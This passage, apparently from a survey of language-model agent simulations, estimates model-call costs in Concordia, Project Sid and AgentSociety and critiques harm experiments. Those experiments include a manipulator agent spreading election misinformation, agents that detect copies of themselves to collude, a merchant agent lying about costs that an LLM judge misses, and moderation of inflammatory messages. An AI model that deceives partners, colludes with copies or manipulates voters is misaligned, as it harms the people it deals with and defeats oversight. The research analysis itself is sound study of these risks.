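| 50 | 350 | 2,800 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 253,000 |

In a small-town election with five agents, the extra calls are affordable. With 500 agents, they account for almost the whole bill.

The number of model calls in a standard Concordia configuration depends on how it informs observers of each action. A general-purpose Game Master that decides in prose who noticed what is the most likely to need a call per observer, at least when agents act one after another. If agents act simultaneously and it resolves their actions together, it can describe the combined result once to each agent, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to the population. In a matrix game, code can calculate and send the payoffs. In the social-media configuration, users can read posts from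 a shared forum, so the Game Master doesn't have to work out who noticed them.

The documentation from United Nations University gives no call counts for these configurations, but its software can log every model call. A researcher can therefore run a scenario with 10 agents and again with 20, then compare the calls per round. If the number of calls doubles, it is growing linearly with the number of agents. If each observer needs a separate call, the number would rise more than threefold under the values assumed above, from 160 to 520.

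Longer prompts can cause the same problem even if the number of calls stays low. If 500 agents each read one new post from every other agent, the program has to send about 250,000 posts to the model per round, whether it packs them into 500 requests or many more. This also applies to systems without a Game Master. The volume stays manageable only if each agent reads a limited number of posts.

Rereading its own history can also make an agent expensive to run. Suppose each step adds 50 tokens to the history and the agent rereads all of it every time. Over 100 steps, it reads 252,500 tokens of history. If a component retrieves only the ten latest events, the total stays below 50,000. But leaving out older events can change the outcome, because a threat from step 12 will be missing from the prompt at step 40.

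Concordia also lets agents rehearse a plan in a nested simulation before acting. If two simulated characters take five turns each, the rehearsal adds ten actions, or 70 calls with the assumed values and no separate calls for observers. One of the builder's templates uses nested simulations for a phishing attack, with four agents and 25 steps. The basic simulation would need 700 calls, and if every agent rehearsed every step, the rehearsals would add 7,000.

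Few measurements of Concordia's running costs are available. The builder's templates have between one and seven agents and run for 4 to 40 steps. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) gives the example of a two-hour, 20-step run that would be worth resuming after a failure. At six minutes per step, each step would have time for 72 consecutive model calls of five seconds each, so a scenario with a handful of agents could plausibly take that long. The builder runs repeated simulations one after another, so five runs at each of three temperatures would take 30 hours at this speed.

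### Project Sid: paying by the minute

Project Sid has no rounds to count. Its modules run at their own speeds, so the cost is

C = N × T × Σ_m (f_m × c_m)

T is the running time in seconds, f_m is the number of model calls per second that module *m* makes for one agent, and c_m is the average price of such a call. The sum covers all the modules, but reflex modules add nothing because they don't call a language model.

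How often modules call the model varies during a run. PIANO activates its social modules selectively in social situations, so an agent mining alone should cost less than one that often talks to others. A faster base model could raise the bill by allowing more calls, if modules start each call as soon as the previous one finishes.

*Project Sid* states neither a total cost nor a number of model calls, but its experiment on professions gives a lower bound. Each villager set itself a new social goal every five to ten seconds. In a 20-minute run, setting these goals would alone take 120 to 240 calls per agent, or 3,600 to 7,200 for the village of 30. Speech, the Cognitive Controller and any other modules that use a language model would add to this.

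A Minecraft day lasts 20 minutes of running time, so a Project Sid agent makes at least 120 to 240 calls per simulated day. An AgentSociety citizen makes roughly 310 to 1,560 calls in a simulated day of 288 rounds, depending on how we read the test. We can't tell which system's agents cost more per simulated day because we don't have call counts for Project Sid's other modules.

The 500-agent simulation of culture and religion lasted 9,000 seconds. If its agents had set goals at the same rate, they would have made 450,000 to 900,000 calls to do so. With an assumed 1,000 input and 30 output tokens per call, these calls would cost $50 to $100 at the cheap model's prices and $2,600 to $5,200 at the expensive model's.

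Assuming a constant prompt length probably underestimates the cost of larger populations. Altera's published prompt for social goals includes a summary of what other people are doing, and the variable's name suggests that it covers everyone the agent knows about. In a village of 30, that could be 29 summaries per request. A town of 300 would need ten times as many requests, and if everyone knew everyone else, each request would include about ten times as many summaries.

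Institutions add very few model calls to the total. In the tax experiment, 28 agents commented on the constitution and 25 voted on the amendments. If each comment and vote took one call, and drafting the amendments, listing those that had passed and rewriting the constitution took one call each, the whole democratic process would take 56 calls. The same agents would use far more calls on their other activities in those 20 minutes.

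Measuring the results can cost almost as much as producing them. If GPT-4o identified professions by labelling every rolling set of five goals separately, an agent with 120 goals would require 116 labelling calls, or nearly one per goal.

### Running the model on local servers

Researchers can avoid paying per token by running an open model on their own or rented computers. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 24 Nvidia A800 graphics processors. Each processor ran its own copy of the model, and a program sent requests to the copies in turn.

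With 30,000 agents in eight groups, AgentSociety took 252 seconds to run a round representing 300 seconds in the city, so it ran faster than real time. With four groups, a round took 327 seconds, which was slower than real time. With 16 groups, the test failed because too many model requests failed.

| Agents | Groups in the fastest successful run | Model calls per round | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
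| 1,000 | 4 | 996 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 2,978 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 9,886 | 81 |
| 30,000 | 8 | 29,870 | 252 |

More groups made environment calls faster but could send the model more requests than it could handle. Piao and colleagues found that 32 groups worked best for 10,000 citizens on DeepSeek's public service, but the same number of agents and groups failed on the local servers. Researchers therefore need to adjust the number of groups to the model service they use.

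At 252 seconds per round, simulating one day for 30,000 agents would take about 20 hours and 484 processor-hours. If renting a processor costs $1 per hour, again an invented price, the total is $484, or 1.6 cents per agent. The same number of tokens would cost $514 from the cheap provider in the earlier example. Which option is cheaper depends on current prices and on how busy the processors are, because a rented processor costs the same when idle.

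In a separate test with 3,000 agents, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, as long as all the requests succeeded. With eight processors or fewer, the simulation failed. A small research group can therefore trade speed for less hardware only if it also limits how many requests the program sends at once.

An ordinary computer may be enough for a few agents. United Nations University recommends at least 8 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, but warns of timeouts on slow machines. By default, its builder waits three minutes for a reply, or five for a reasoning model. Local servers also keep the data private, which may matter to researchers who build agents from interviews with real people.

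### Replacing calls with code

Code costs almost nothing to run, and it can make the simulation better as well as cheaper. Zhang and colleagues tested this with movement data from 169 residents of Beijing. In one version, agents used AgentSociety's city, with its real map and travel times. In the other, a language model chose the type of place, named a destination, guessed its distance and estimated the travel time. The team compared both with the residents' actual behaviour. Lower scores mean a closer match:

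| Feature compared | Coded city | City described by a language model | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely people moved | 0.023 | 0.427 | 0.024 |
| Places visited per day | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.073 | 0.158 | 0.131 |
| Order of intentions | 0.094 | 0.241 | 0.391 |

The city simulated in code did better on every measure than the city described by a language model. Invented distances probably hurt the described city's results most, since the model had no map. A stronger model might have described Beijing more accurately, but it would also have cost more.

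Act2Loc, in the last column, is a conventional program that generates travel patterns using machine learning and fixed rules. It matched people's movements almost as well as the agents in the coded city did, but was much worse at reproducing the order of their intentions. Language-model agents may therefore add little to a study of traffic alone, but the model calls seem more worthwhile if the researcher wants to know why people travel.

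Project Sid could easily have made a similar saving. After the vote on taxes, it used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model than GPT-4o, to read the results and list the amendments that had passed. A few lines of code could do this for free and without error. If the model listed a rejected amendment by mistake, the villagers would live under a law they had voted down, and an observer might suspect fraud.

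Another way to avoid calls is to leave some agents inactive. In Concordia's social-media configuration, a researcher can set the probability that a user is active. Setting it to 10% should cut users' calls by about nine-tenths. But because users are activated at random, one who has just read a furious accusation may wait several steps before answering, and a real user would probably be quicker. Tying activity to recent messages would be more realistic, though it would also help arguments escalate.

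All these savings restrict what agents can do or when they can do it. In a study of rumours, using code instead of a language model to plan agents' routes seems harmless, but using code to decide whether they forward a message would remove the behaviour being studied.

### Batching and caching

The software on Zhang and colleagues' servers automatically batches requests, meaning it processes several together, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per batch. Their average request is 348 tokens, so about 23 complete requests fit in a batch. Batching makes better use of each processor and doesn't require agents to share information or decisions.

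Some providers also charge less for batches of requests that can wait, often for up to a day. The discount is little use during a simulation, because agents need the results of one round before they can start the next. If every round took a day, 288 rounds would take more than nine months. The discount is more useful for work that can wait until the simulation ends, such as Altera's labelling of professions.

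A provider can cache, or store for reuse, the processed beginning of a prompt, so that later requests with the same beginning cost less. Researchers can benefit from this by putting the general instructions first and the agent's changing situation last. The savings may be small in AgentSociety, because its prompts are short and much of their text presumably differs from citizen to citizen.

Storing complete replies saves more but can distort the results. If 50 agents have the same personality and see the same rumour, the program could request one reply and reuse it for all of them. They would then all forward the rumour or all ignore it, whereas with separate calls perhaps 30 would forward it. The cache would therefore cause most of the herd behaviour that a researcher measured in such a population.

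Concordia has a milder version of this, in which a component can keep its last result for several steps. An agent's answer to "What kind of person am I?" rarely needs to change every hour, so updating it once a day saves model calls. Its view of whether its neighbour is dangerous should be updated more often.

### What a cheaper model can change

Switching to a cheaper model saves the most money, but it can also change the result. Altera's agents needed GPT-4o to make progress in collecting Minecraft items, while Zhang and colleagues' small model reproduced several patterns of daily life in Beijing. These tasks are very different. To visit a shop, an agent needs a sensible intention and the city's code supplies the route, whereas getting a diamond in Minecraft takes a long series of correct steps.

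Small models have improved since 2024, so a current one may well manage what only GPT-4o could do in Altera's test. If so, a society like Project Sid's would now be much cheaper to run. Outsiders can't rerun Altera's agents to check this, but they can try the prompts Altera published for social goals, feedback on the constitution and voting. This would show whether a small model gives sensible single replies, but not whether its agents would still behave sensibly after four hours.

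Using a weak model can lead researchers to overestimate accidental harm and underestimate deliberate harm. In the fishing pond, for example, a weak model might not work out that five fish each is the most the agents can safely take, and they would destroy their food supply through an arithmetic error. It might also fail to plan a secret agreement that would let some agents take more than others.

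People also make mistakes with sums, so a stronger model is not automatically a better stand-in for them. But the model's mistakes should at least resemble the ones people make. If the agents represent AI systems that a company plans to deploy, the choice is simpler, because the simulation should use the same model as the company.

Mixing models can reduce the cost without weakening every agent. If 1% of the 10,000 citizens used the expensive model and the rest used the cheap one, a round of 54,075 calls would cost about $6 instead of $219. If the 100 stronger agents were the politicians or fraudsters, their success could come from the difference between the models, so the researcher should also run the scenario with the roles reversed.

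In Concordia, the Game Master may make more model calls than the agents, so reducing its running costs could save money. It seems safer to do this by handling some of its work in code than by using a weaker model, because the Game Master's errors become facts for everyone, while an agent's error initially affects only that agent. For example, if a weaker model fails to account for a bridge's collapse, every agent can still cross the bridge.

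A small trial can test whether the cheaper model is good enough. With ten agents, 30 rounds and 5.4 calls per agent in each round, one run of the pond simulation would need 1,620 calls. At AgentSociety's average prompt length, that would cost about $6.60 with the expensive model and 12 cents with the cheap one, so the researcher can afford to run it many times with both and compare how often the fish run out. A clear difference between the models would be a good reason not to scale up with the cheap one, though similar results with ten agents would not guarantee similar results with 10,000.

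## Experiments on harm in Concordia

Most published Concordia experiments on harm are not much bigger than the ten-agent trial just described. The largest had 100 agents, but the effect its designers were looking for appeared only in their smaller, 20-agent version. The experiments are mainly about failures to cooperate and voter manipulation. In each, a bad outcome could come from the agents' choices, from payoffs or prompts that the researchers wrote, or from the Game Master's narration, and few of the researchers ran the comparisons needed to distinguish these causes.

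### Cooperating with strangers

The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024 tested whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around the model, such as what an agent remembers and which questions it answers before acting.

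The organisers wrote five kinds of situation:

- Two to four fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers facing a wage cut decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's pay, but anyone who keeps working still earns a wage in the meantime.
- Friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, which the elders also have to sell to their own villagers.
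- Contestants in a reality show alternate between talking and playing short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For the final evaluation, the organisers varied the time, the place and the number of players to produce 14 scenarios that the teams had never seen. They also wrote the agents' partners, known as background players, some of which were naively generous, some stubborn, and some cooperative only with those who cooperated. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but the organisers included a few uncooperative groups to test whether agents would detect them.

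Each scenario had one of two population mixes. If five workers are deciding whether to strike, a "resident" scenario makes most of them, say four, copies of the submitted agent and the fifth a background player. A "visitor" scenario puts one copy among four background players. An agent that always strikes would do well among its own copies, but as a visitor it would lose its wages for nothing if everyone else kept working.

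### What a score of 0.426 means

After the Game Master had determined the outcome of a scenario, another language-model component gave each agent a score. Because the scenarios used different scales, the organisers converted each score *s* to a number between 0 and 1:

s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. The average was 0.426 (standard error 0.005), which does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. The theoretical maximum may have been impossible to reach whenever the partners refused to cooperate.

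The small standard error also understates the uncertainty about how agents would do in other scenarios of this kind. The average score varied greatly between scenarios and approached 0.9 in one. If we assume that scenario averages typically lie 0.2 away from the overall mean, this uncertainty is 0.2/√14, or about 0.05, which is ten times the reported error.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require. Agents did worse where they needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. However, the labels overlap. The strike and the reality show both require persuasion, calculation and the discouragement of antisocial behaviour, so it is hard to tell from poor results in these two scenarios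 which ability the agents lacked.

Only five submissions clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". The best submissions then played against one another and the baseline. The table shows their Elo ratings, a measure from chess based on who outperforms whom. Only the order within each column matters, because the two columns involve different opponents.

| Agent | Elo in the evaluation | Elo in the final |
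|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind, which switches between several "expert" personalities depending on its opponents, led the evaluation but finished last in the final, behind the baseline, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. Cgcal, which looks for common ground while also pursuing its own profit, won under all four methods. A developer who had tested MegaMind only with the organisers' players would have had little warning of its poor result in the final, so research on failures of cooperation needs to vary the partners as well as the situation.

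### Selfishness or confusion?

The organisers designed the payoffs so that agents usually benefited from cooperating. When workers failed to strike or villages failed to unite, the agents had made that decision themselves, under a temptation built into the scenario. But they did not always think the decision through. Smith and colleagues observed selfish choices, but also agents that got distracted from their task or lost sight of their goals, often because of the model's limitations. Contestants also complained that agents said one thing and did another. A worker who promises to strike and then turns up at the factory may have betrayed his colleagues or just lost track of his goal.

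To investigate this, the organisers had a language model summarise the strategy in each agent's code and judge whether the agent's logged behaviour matched it. This is a sensible check, but one of the published examples shows its limits. A merchant named Maeve tells a customer that she paid two coins for each apple, offers them at one and a half, and comes down to one and a quarter. Either she made a loss or she lied to a trading partner about what she had paid. The model's summary mentions neither possibility and describes her as patient, adaptable and showing "cooperative intent".

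We can't tell how much the Game Master contributed to the results, because Smith and colleagues report results with only one base model and describe no test in which a different Game Master or scorer handled the same actions. The effect of turn order is equally unclear, because the contest ran on Concordia 1.8.9, which predates the interchangeable engines of version 2.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase, when teams could submit a new version every day and see the result. The teams may have tuned their agents to the practice scenarios. The contest is therefore good evidence that agents built on a small model from 2024 cooperated unreliably with strangers, but it doesn't show how well a current model would do.

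### A liar on social media

*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of manipulation in Concordia, connects the library to a server running Mastodon, an open-source platform similar to Twitter. Agents have accounts that they use to read their feeds, post, reply, and follow or block each other. The study removes most of the offline world, and with it most of what the Game Master would otherwise narrate. The server keeps the exact text of agents' posts, including any lies.

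The setting is Storhampton, a fictitious town about to elect a mayor. The candidates are Bill, who promises new jobs and tax breaks for industry, and Bradley, who wants stricter environmental rules and more social programmes. The simulation covers 24 hours in half-hour steps, and at every step the agents answer a survey about who they would vote for and how much they like each candidate. All agents use GPT-4o-mini.

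The team compared three conditions with 20 and with 100 agents, apparently with a single run of each:

| Condition | What the team changed | Result with 20 agents | Result with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Bradley starts ahead but loses his lead | Similar |
| Biased voters | All voters care about a stable job and not about the environment | Bill leads from the start | Similar |
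| Manipulator | One agent, Glenn, promotes Bill by underhanded means such as misinformation | Bradley's lead is mostly gone after five steps | Much like the control |

The second condition provides little evidence about manipulation, because the researchers told every voter to hold the opinion that favours Bill, and the voters then favoured him. This is a common problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies with language-model agents, found that about half of the prompts contained constraints that determined the outcome in advance.

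Glenn's case is more interesting. The team wrote his motive into his goal, so it did not emerge, but the other voters received no such instruction, and any change in their votes would be a real effect of the interaction. However, three details of the experiment make that effect hard to assess.

Bradley also lost his lead in the control, where there was no manipulation. Glenn therefore seems to have made the change happen sooner, which is a weaker result than swinging an election. In its summary, the team goes further and describes manipulation as affecting election results.

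Glenn was also more active than the others. An ordinary agent opened the app at five preset times and Glenn at ten, and both had an additional 15% chance of opening it at every step. If the preset and random openings add up, Glenn opened the app about 17 times that day and each of the others about 12 times. An honest supporter of Bill who posted as often as Glenn might have had the same effect, but the team did not test this.

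Finally, Glenn could vote. In a town of 20, each vote counts for five percentage points, so part of the shift may be Glenn's own vote changing because of his instructions. With 100 agents, his vote counts for only one point.

The voters' design probably also made them easy to influence. One of their components prompts them to consider how recent events affect their view of a candidate, whereas real voters often scroll past a political post without reconsidering anything.

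### Why did Bradley lose his lead without Glenn?

Puelma Touzel and colleagues suspect that Bradley led at first in the control because the agents' base model has the left-leaning tendency that several studies have found in language models. They suggest that social interaction among the agents then overrode this bias.

But the agents may also have changed for reasons other than persuasion. *ID-RAG* (2025), which proposes a new way for agents to retrieve facts about their own identity, treats long-term coherence as a central challenge. A voter agent that gradually stops acting in line with the personality in its prompt might come to favour another candidate without reading any arguments. The shared description of the town could also have influenced the agents, because it describes a heated campaign in which critics attack both candidates.

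A simple test would be to let the agents answer the survey all day without access to Mastodon. If Bradley still lost his lead, the posts would not be the cause. In a run with 20 agents that combined biased voters with a manipulator, the team replaced the agents' random personality traits with values from real survey respondents and got similar results. This suggests that the choice of traits made little difference in that run, but it doesn't explain the change in the control.

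### Why the effect disappeared among 100 agents

The team attributes the missing effect in the larger town to dilution and concludes that the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population. With one run per condition, chance could also explain the difference. But the follower rule the team used to generate the network makes dilution quite likely.

Everyone follows both candidates. Two other agents follow each other with probability 0.2, and if they don't, one follows the other with probability 0.15. Assuming the program considers the mutual tie once for each pair, the chance that a given agent follows Glenn is

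0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32

Glenn therefore reaches about a third of the town directly, whatever its size, but in the larger town he competes with more accounts in each follower's feed. If the totals include the candidates, a follower of Glenn follows about eight accounts in the town of 20 and about 34 in the town of 100, so his share of the accounts in her feed drops from about 12% to 3%.

This is a property of the rule, not of small or large towns. In a real town of 10,000, hardly anyone follows 3,200 neighbours. If agents followed about eight accounts regardless of population, Glenn would keep his share of each follower's feed but reach only a handful of people, and his influence would depend on whether they passed his claims on. The finding that one liar can't sway 100 agents may not hold under that rule.

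*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) says that a 2024 simulation, apparently this one, demonstrated how manipulators can influence voting behaviour and election outcomes. The results with 20 agents support this only weakly, and the results with 100 agents don't support it.

### A newspaper with a bias

A successor by the same team, *SandboxSocial* (2025), addresses some of these weaknesses. Its agents can process images, and their personalities come from the posts of Reddit users. The most useful addition for research on manipulation is an account that follows a fixed script. In the example, the *Storhampton Gazette* posts real headlines with pictures, after a language model has adapted them to favour one candidate.

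To check that the headlines were slanted as intended, Puelma Touzel and colleagues measured the positive and negative sentiment of each one and averaged the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative. An average above zero means the coverage is mostly positive. A researcher can therefore vary the amount of bias and compare it with the change in votes. Because the script is fixed, all runs can receive identical headlines, whereas Glenn would write different lies in each run.

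The paper is a four-page software demonstration and reports no effect of the slanted news on the vote. The simulator's developers recommend it for gathering intuitions and finding plausible situations that deserve further study. It stores every prompt and reply, so a researcher could check whether a voter who switched to Bill had seen the headline first.

### Houses under different governments

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, ran similar economies in Concordia and the AI-Economist. Agents in the AI-Economist don't use a language model. They use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In both systems, agents can build houses, trade them, or trade their building skills. Dizaji wanted to know which activity flourishes under which government.

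He compared an individualistic system, a collectivist one, and a system in between, in which agents vote and the government implements the result. In the AI-Economist, the middle system produced the most building relative to trading. In Concordia, the result depended on the Game Master. Agents seemed to build the most under the collectivist system when the Game Master prioritized equality, and under the individualistic system when it prioritized productivity.

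This dependence on the Game Master is the most important result for research on harm. Someone who ran only one of the two versions might have concluded that a particular form of government discourages people from building homes. The study doesn't show that biased narration caused the difference, because the Game Master also acts much like the AI-Economist's central planner and may have changed the agents' incentives through its policies. A researcher could separate these two possible causes by putting the taxes and voting rules into code and giving the narrator no goal of its own.

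The disagreement between the two programs is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learners adapt to a reward over a very large number of steps, while Concordia's agents act on a language model's prediction of what a person like them would do. Either could be closer to human behaviour, and Dizaji did not compare them with data from real economies. He calls the work exploratory and says its findings need further evaluation.

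Dizaji tested extractive institutions, the most harmful form of government, only in the AI-Economist. There he split the middle system into inclusive, arbitrary and extractive institutions, and found the most building relative to trading under the inclusive ones. His Concordia experiments leave out this distinction, so they don't show how language-model agents would behave under a government that exploits them.

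### Fisheries, strikes and secret agreements

United Nations University provides Concordia templates for a shared fishery, strikes, disinformation and phishing. Its May 2026 article, *Democratizing Generative Agent-Based Simulation for Sustainable Development Goals*, pairs the fishery with questions such as whether a community can manage a common resource without a central authority, but does not answer them. According to the university, the source code, released later, came with nine completed sample runs, but these mainly show that the software works.

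The templates still need some care before they can support a finding. The university describes the choices in its strike scenario as "strike", "scab" and "wait". "Scab" is an insult for a strikebreaker, so some agents may avoid that option if they see the word. A neutral label such as "work today" would avoid this. The scenario also lets the boss reward those who stay at work, so a strike might fail mainly because of the size of the reward, which the researcher can vary.

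Studies that measure the collapse of a shared resource mostly use GovSim, a simulator made for this purpose. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a setup in which five agents with the same base model privately state each month how much they want to harvest, and can then talk. The researchers record how long the resource survives, how much each agent gains and how equally they share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents govern a shared resource themselves. It cites Concordia but runs its experiments in GovSim.

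Research on collusion has gone elsewhere too. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses OASIS, the simulator of social-media platforms, to which its developers first had to add private channels and a group memory so that malicious agents could coordinate. *Colosseum* (2026) uses a framework called Terrarium, in which researchers can read the agents' communication without taking part. It distinguishes the collusion that a prompt asks for, λ_spec, from the collusion that shows in the agents' behaviour, λ_emp. Collusion is unprompted if

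λ_spec = 0 and λ_emp > 0

If the prompt asks for collusion and the agents merely talk about it, *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper".

By this definition, the Concordia Contest included some attempts at prompted collusion. One team's agent tries to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Another team's agent, Sherlock, also looks for copies of itself and changes its strategy when it finds any. This makes sense in a resident scenario, where copies are in the majority. In a market, the same behaviour could be a cartel among sellers that use the same software. The two agents ranked 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the evaluation, but the organisers measured overall scores, not what the remaining players lost.

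No published study seems to have tested unprompted collusion or the collapse of a shared resource in Concordia, although nothing in the library prevents such tests. To test for collusion, a researcher could give several merchants a private way to talk, without mentioning price fixing, and compare their prices with those from a run without the private channel.

### How large the populations were

The largest population in the harm experiments described here is 100 agents, in Storhampton, and the largest in which anyone reported a harmful effect is 20. Computing time does not explain these small populations, since Puelma Touzel and colleagues simulated a day with 20 agents in under two and a half hours, for $10, and a day with 100 agents in about three hours.

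They reached this speed by running much of the agents' work in parallel and leaving out most of the offline world. The same simulation had previously taken more than eight hours with 20 agents. A study of bribery or intimidation on the street would need the offline world, and might not scale nearly as well.

Adding agents would not have made the Storhampton result more convincing. Twenty runs with 20 agents each would show how often Bradley loses his lead without Glenn's help, and would cost $200 at the reported price. A run with five manipulators among 100 agents would test the dilution theory, and would cost about $50 at the same price per agent.

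## Experiments on harm in AgentSociety and Project Sid

AgentSociety and Project Sid can hold many more agents than the 100 in Storhampton, but their developers used little of that capacity to study harm. AgentSociety has run more than 10,000 agents at once, but its developers mention using no more than "hundreds" in any experiment on persuasion or harmful messages. Altera analysed culture and religion in one society of 500 agents, and did its most careful work on collective behaviour with 29 agents.

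| Experiment | System | Agents | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization over gun control | AgentSociety | Not stated | Not stated |
| Inflammatory messages | AgentSociety | "Hundreds" | Not stated |
| Campaigns for greener travel | AgentSociety | 200 | Not stated |
| Taxation | Project Sid | 29 | Four per condition |
| Memes and religion | Project Sid | 500 | One |

### Gun control and the echo chamber

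To study polarization, Piao and colleagues had citizens discuss gun control. In the control group, supporters and opponents talked without interference. Afterwards, 39% held more polarized opinions and 33% held more moderate ones. A second group received only persuasive messages that agreed with what each citizen already thought, and 52% became more polarized. The third group received only messages that argued against each citizen's opinion, and 89% became more moderate while the other 11% changed sides.

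Piao and colleagues interpret the 52% as the effect of an echo chamber, in which people who keep hearing their own views come to hold them more strongly. On a real platform, an echo chamber forms because users follow people they agree with, or because an algorithm shows them posts they agree with. Here the experimenters decided who heard what, so the experiment shows how agents behave in an echo chamber but doesn't test whether they would form one.

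Even the effect of being inside is uncertain, because the gap between 52% and 39% is only 13 percentage points. If each group had 100 citizens who changed their minds independently, the margin of error for the gap, at 95% confidence, would be

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points either way, and chance could explain the difference. With 1,000 citizens per group, the margin would be about 4 points. The effect of opposing messages is much larger. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between 89% and 33% even with 20 citizens per group.

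The control group also differs from the others in more than one way. Its citizens had ordinary conversations, while the others received messages meant to persuade. Citizens in the like-minded group may have become more extreme because they heard only one side, or because they heard better arguments than usual. A fourth group that received equally persuasive messages from both sides would help separate these explanations.

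The percentages also measure only how many citizens moved, while whether the society has become more divided depends on how far they moved. Suppose 100 citizens start two points from the middle of AgentSociety's ten-point opinion scale. If 52 of them move one point outwards and 48 move two points inwards, most citizens have become more polarized, but their average distance from the middle has dropped from 2 to 1.56.

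The result for the group that heard only opposing views is also surprising, because the two percentages add up to 100, so apparently no agent kept its opinion or hardened its position. Training tends to make commercial language models agreeable, and agents built on them may be easier to persuade than people. Piao and colleagues suggest that exposure to opposing opinions could effectively curb polarization. They compared the agents' trips in their hurricane experiment with records of real trips, but they describe no such comparison with human data for gun control.

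*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing an echo chamber that agents build themselves. In the study, thousands of agents formed their own social network through conversation. They clustered with others like themselves, and the researchers describe the resulting polarization as human-like. Because the agents chose their contacts, the clustering is better evidence of emergence than the 52% figure. Five of the study's seven authors also worked on AgentSociety, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

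### Outrage over a real case

AgentSociety's experiment on inflammatory messages uses a real event. In 2022, a video of a woman chained in a shed near the Chinese city of Xuzhou caused outrage across the country. Piao and colleagues built four versions of a simulation around the case:

- In the control version, selected citizens start with messages that are not inflammatory.
- In the inflammatory version, some citizens start with emotionally charged and selective messages instead.
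- In the version with suspensions, the platform's supervisor uses a language model to detect inflammatory messages, and suspends accounts that repeatedly share them.
- In the version with broken ties, the supervisor permanently removes the connection between two citizens when it detects an inflammatory message passing between them.

The inflammatory messages reached more citizens than the ordinary ones and provoked stronger emotions. Suspending accounts reduced both the spread and the emotions more than cutting social ties did. Piao and colleagues describe these differences with words such as "substantially higher" and "moderate", and don't report the number of runs or a margin of error.

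The researchers wrote the messages, chose which citizens had them first and set the rules of punishment. The citizens themselves forwarded some messages more than others, which is a real result of their interaction. The rise in emotions is less informative, because the citizens' built-in emotion scores make it likely.

The advantage of suspensions may also follow largely from how the researchers defined the two punishments. Suppose an angry citizen messages 20 contacts in turn, and that flagged messages are still delivered. If the supervisor suspends accounts after three flagged messages, the citizen reaches only three contacts. If it only breaks ties, the citizen reaches all 20, because each tie breaks after the message has been delivered. With a threshold of 30 messages, however, the citizen could reach everyone before being suspended, while breaking ties would at least prevent repeated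 messages to the same contact. Piao and colleagues mention "a certain threshold" without saying what it is, so their ranking may not hold if the threshold is higher.

Detection was probably also easier than on a real platform. Language models wrote the citizens' messages, and a language model judged them. People use sarcasm, pictures and coded expressions to get past moderators, while the simulated citizens had no particular reason to disguise what they wrote. The base model's training data may also have included coverage of the Xuzhou case, in which case the citizens could be repeating the public's reaction rather than developing their own.

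The spread of these messages also may not have been harmful. When the researchers interviewed the citizens, many said they had shared the news out of sympathy, worry or a sense of duty to tell others. They wanted public attention and a response from institutions. Suspending their accounts would make the city calmer, but it might also help officials ignore a woman in chains. The experiment measures reach and emotion, which would fall whether the suspensions prevented harm or caused it. A study of misinformation would also have to measure which false claims the citizens believed and how many true messages the supervisor suppressed.

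*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a simulation by Li and colleagues in which encouraging comments did little to reduce misinformation, while blocking particular influencers and labelling messages with accuracy scores both worked well. Both measures worked best in scale-free networks, where a few accounts have a very large number of connections. The result for influencers agrees with AgentSociety's result for suspensions. Labelling is gentler because it leaves everyone free to speak, and it would be useful to test it on the Xuzhou messages.

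### Six campaigns for greener travel

AgentSociety's newest experiment has a harmless subject, but its method could be used to study how harmful norms spread. Piao and colleagues invited six research teams to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in a more environmentally friendly way. Each team had a budget of 100,000 units of money. On the first day, the teams could talk to a limited number of residents for free, put up posters for 1,000 each, or make an announcement to the whole city for 10,000. On the second day, the teams had to stop, and the researchers surveyed the residents and recorded how they travelled.

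All six campaigns made the residents' answers greener and reduced the estimated emissions from their trips. The most successful team relied heavily on personal norms, which present an action as a moral obligation to oneself. A team that mostly told residents what others expected of them had only moderate success. There were only six teams, and they also differed in other ways, so this suggests but does not prove that moral appeals work better.

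This experiment is stronger than the one on gun control because it measures travel as well as opinions. A citizen who claims to love cycling but drives still adds to the emissions. The survey is weaker because option A is the greenest answer to all ten questions. If citizens tend to pick the first option, that alone would not explain why their answers became greener than the baseline, but it could leave less room for improvement. Shuffling the options would solve this.

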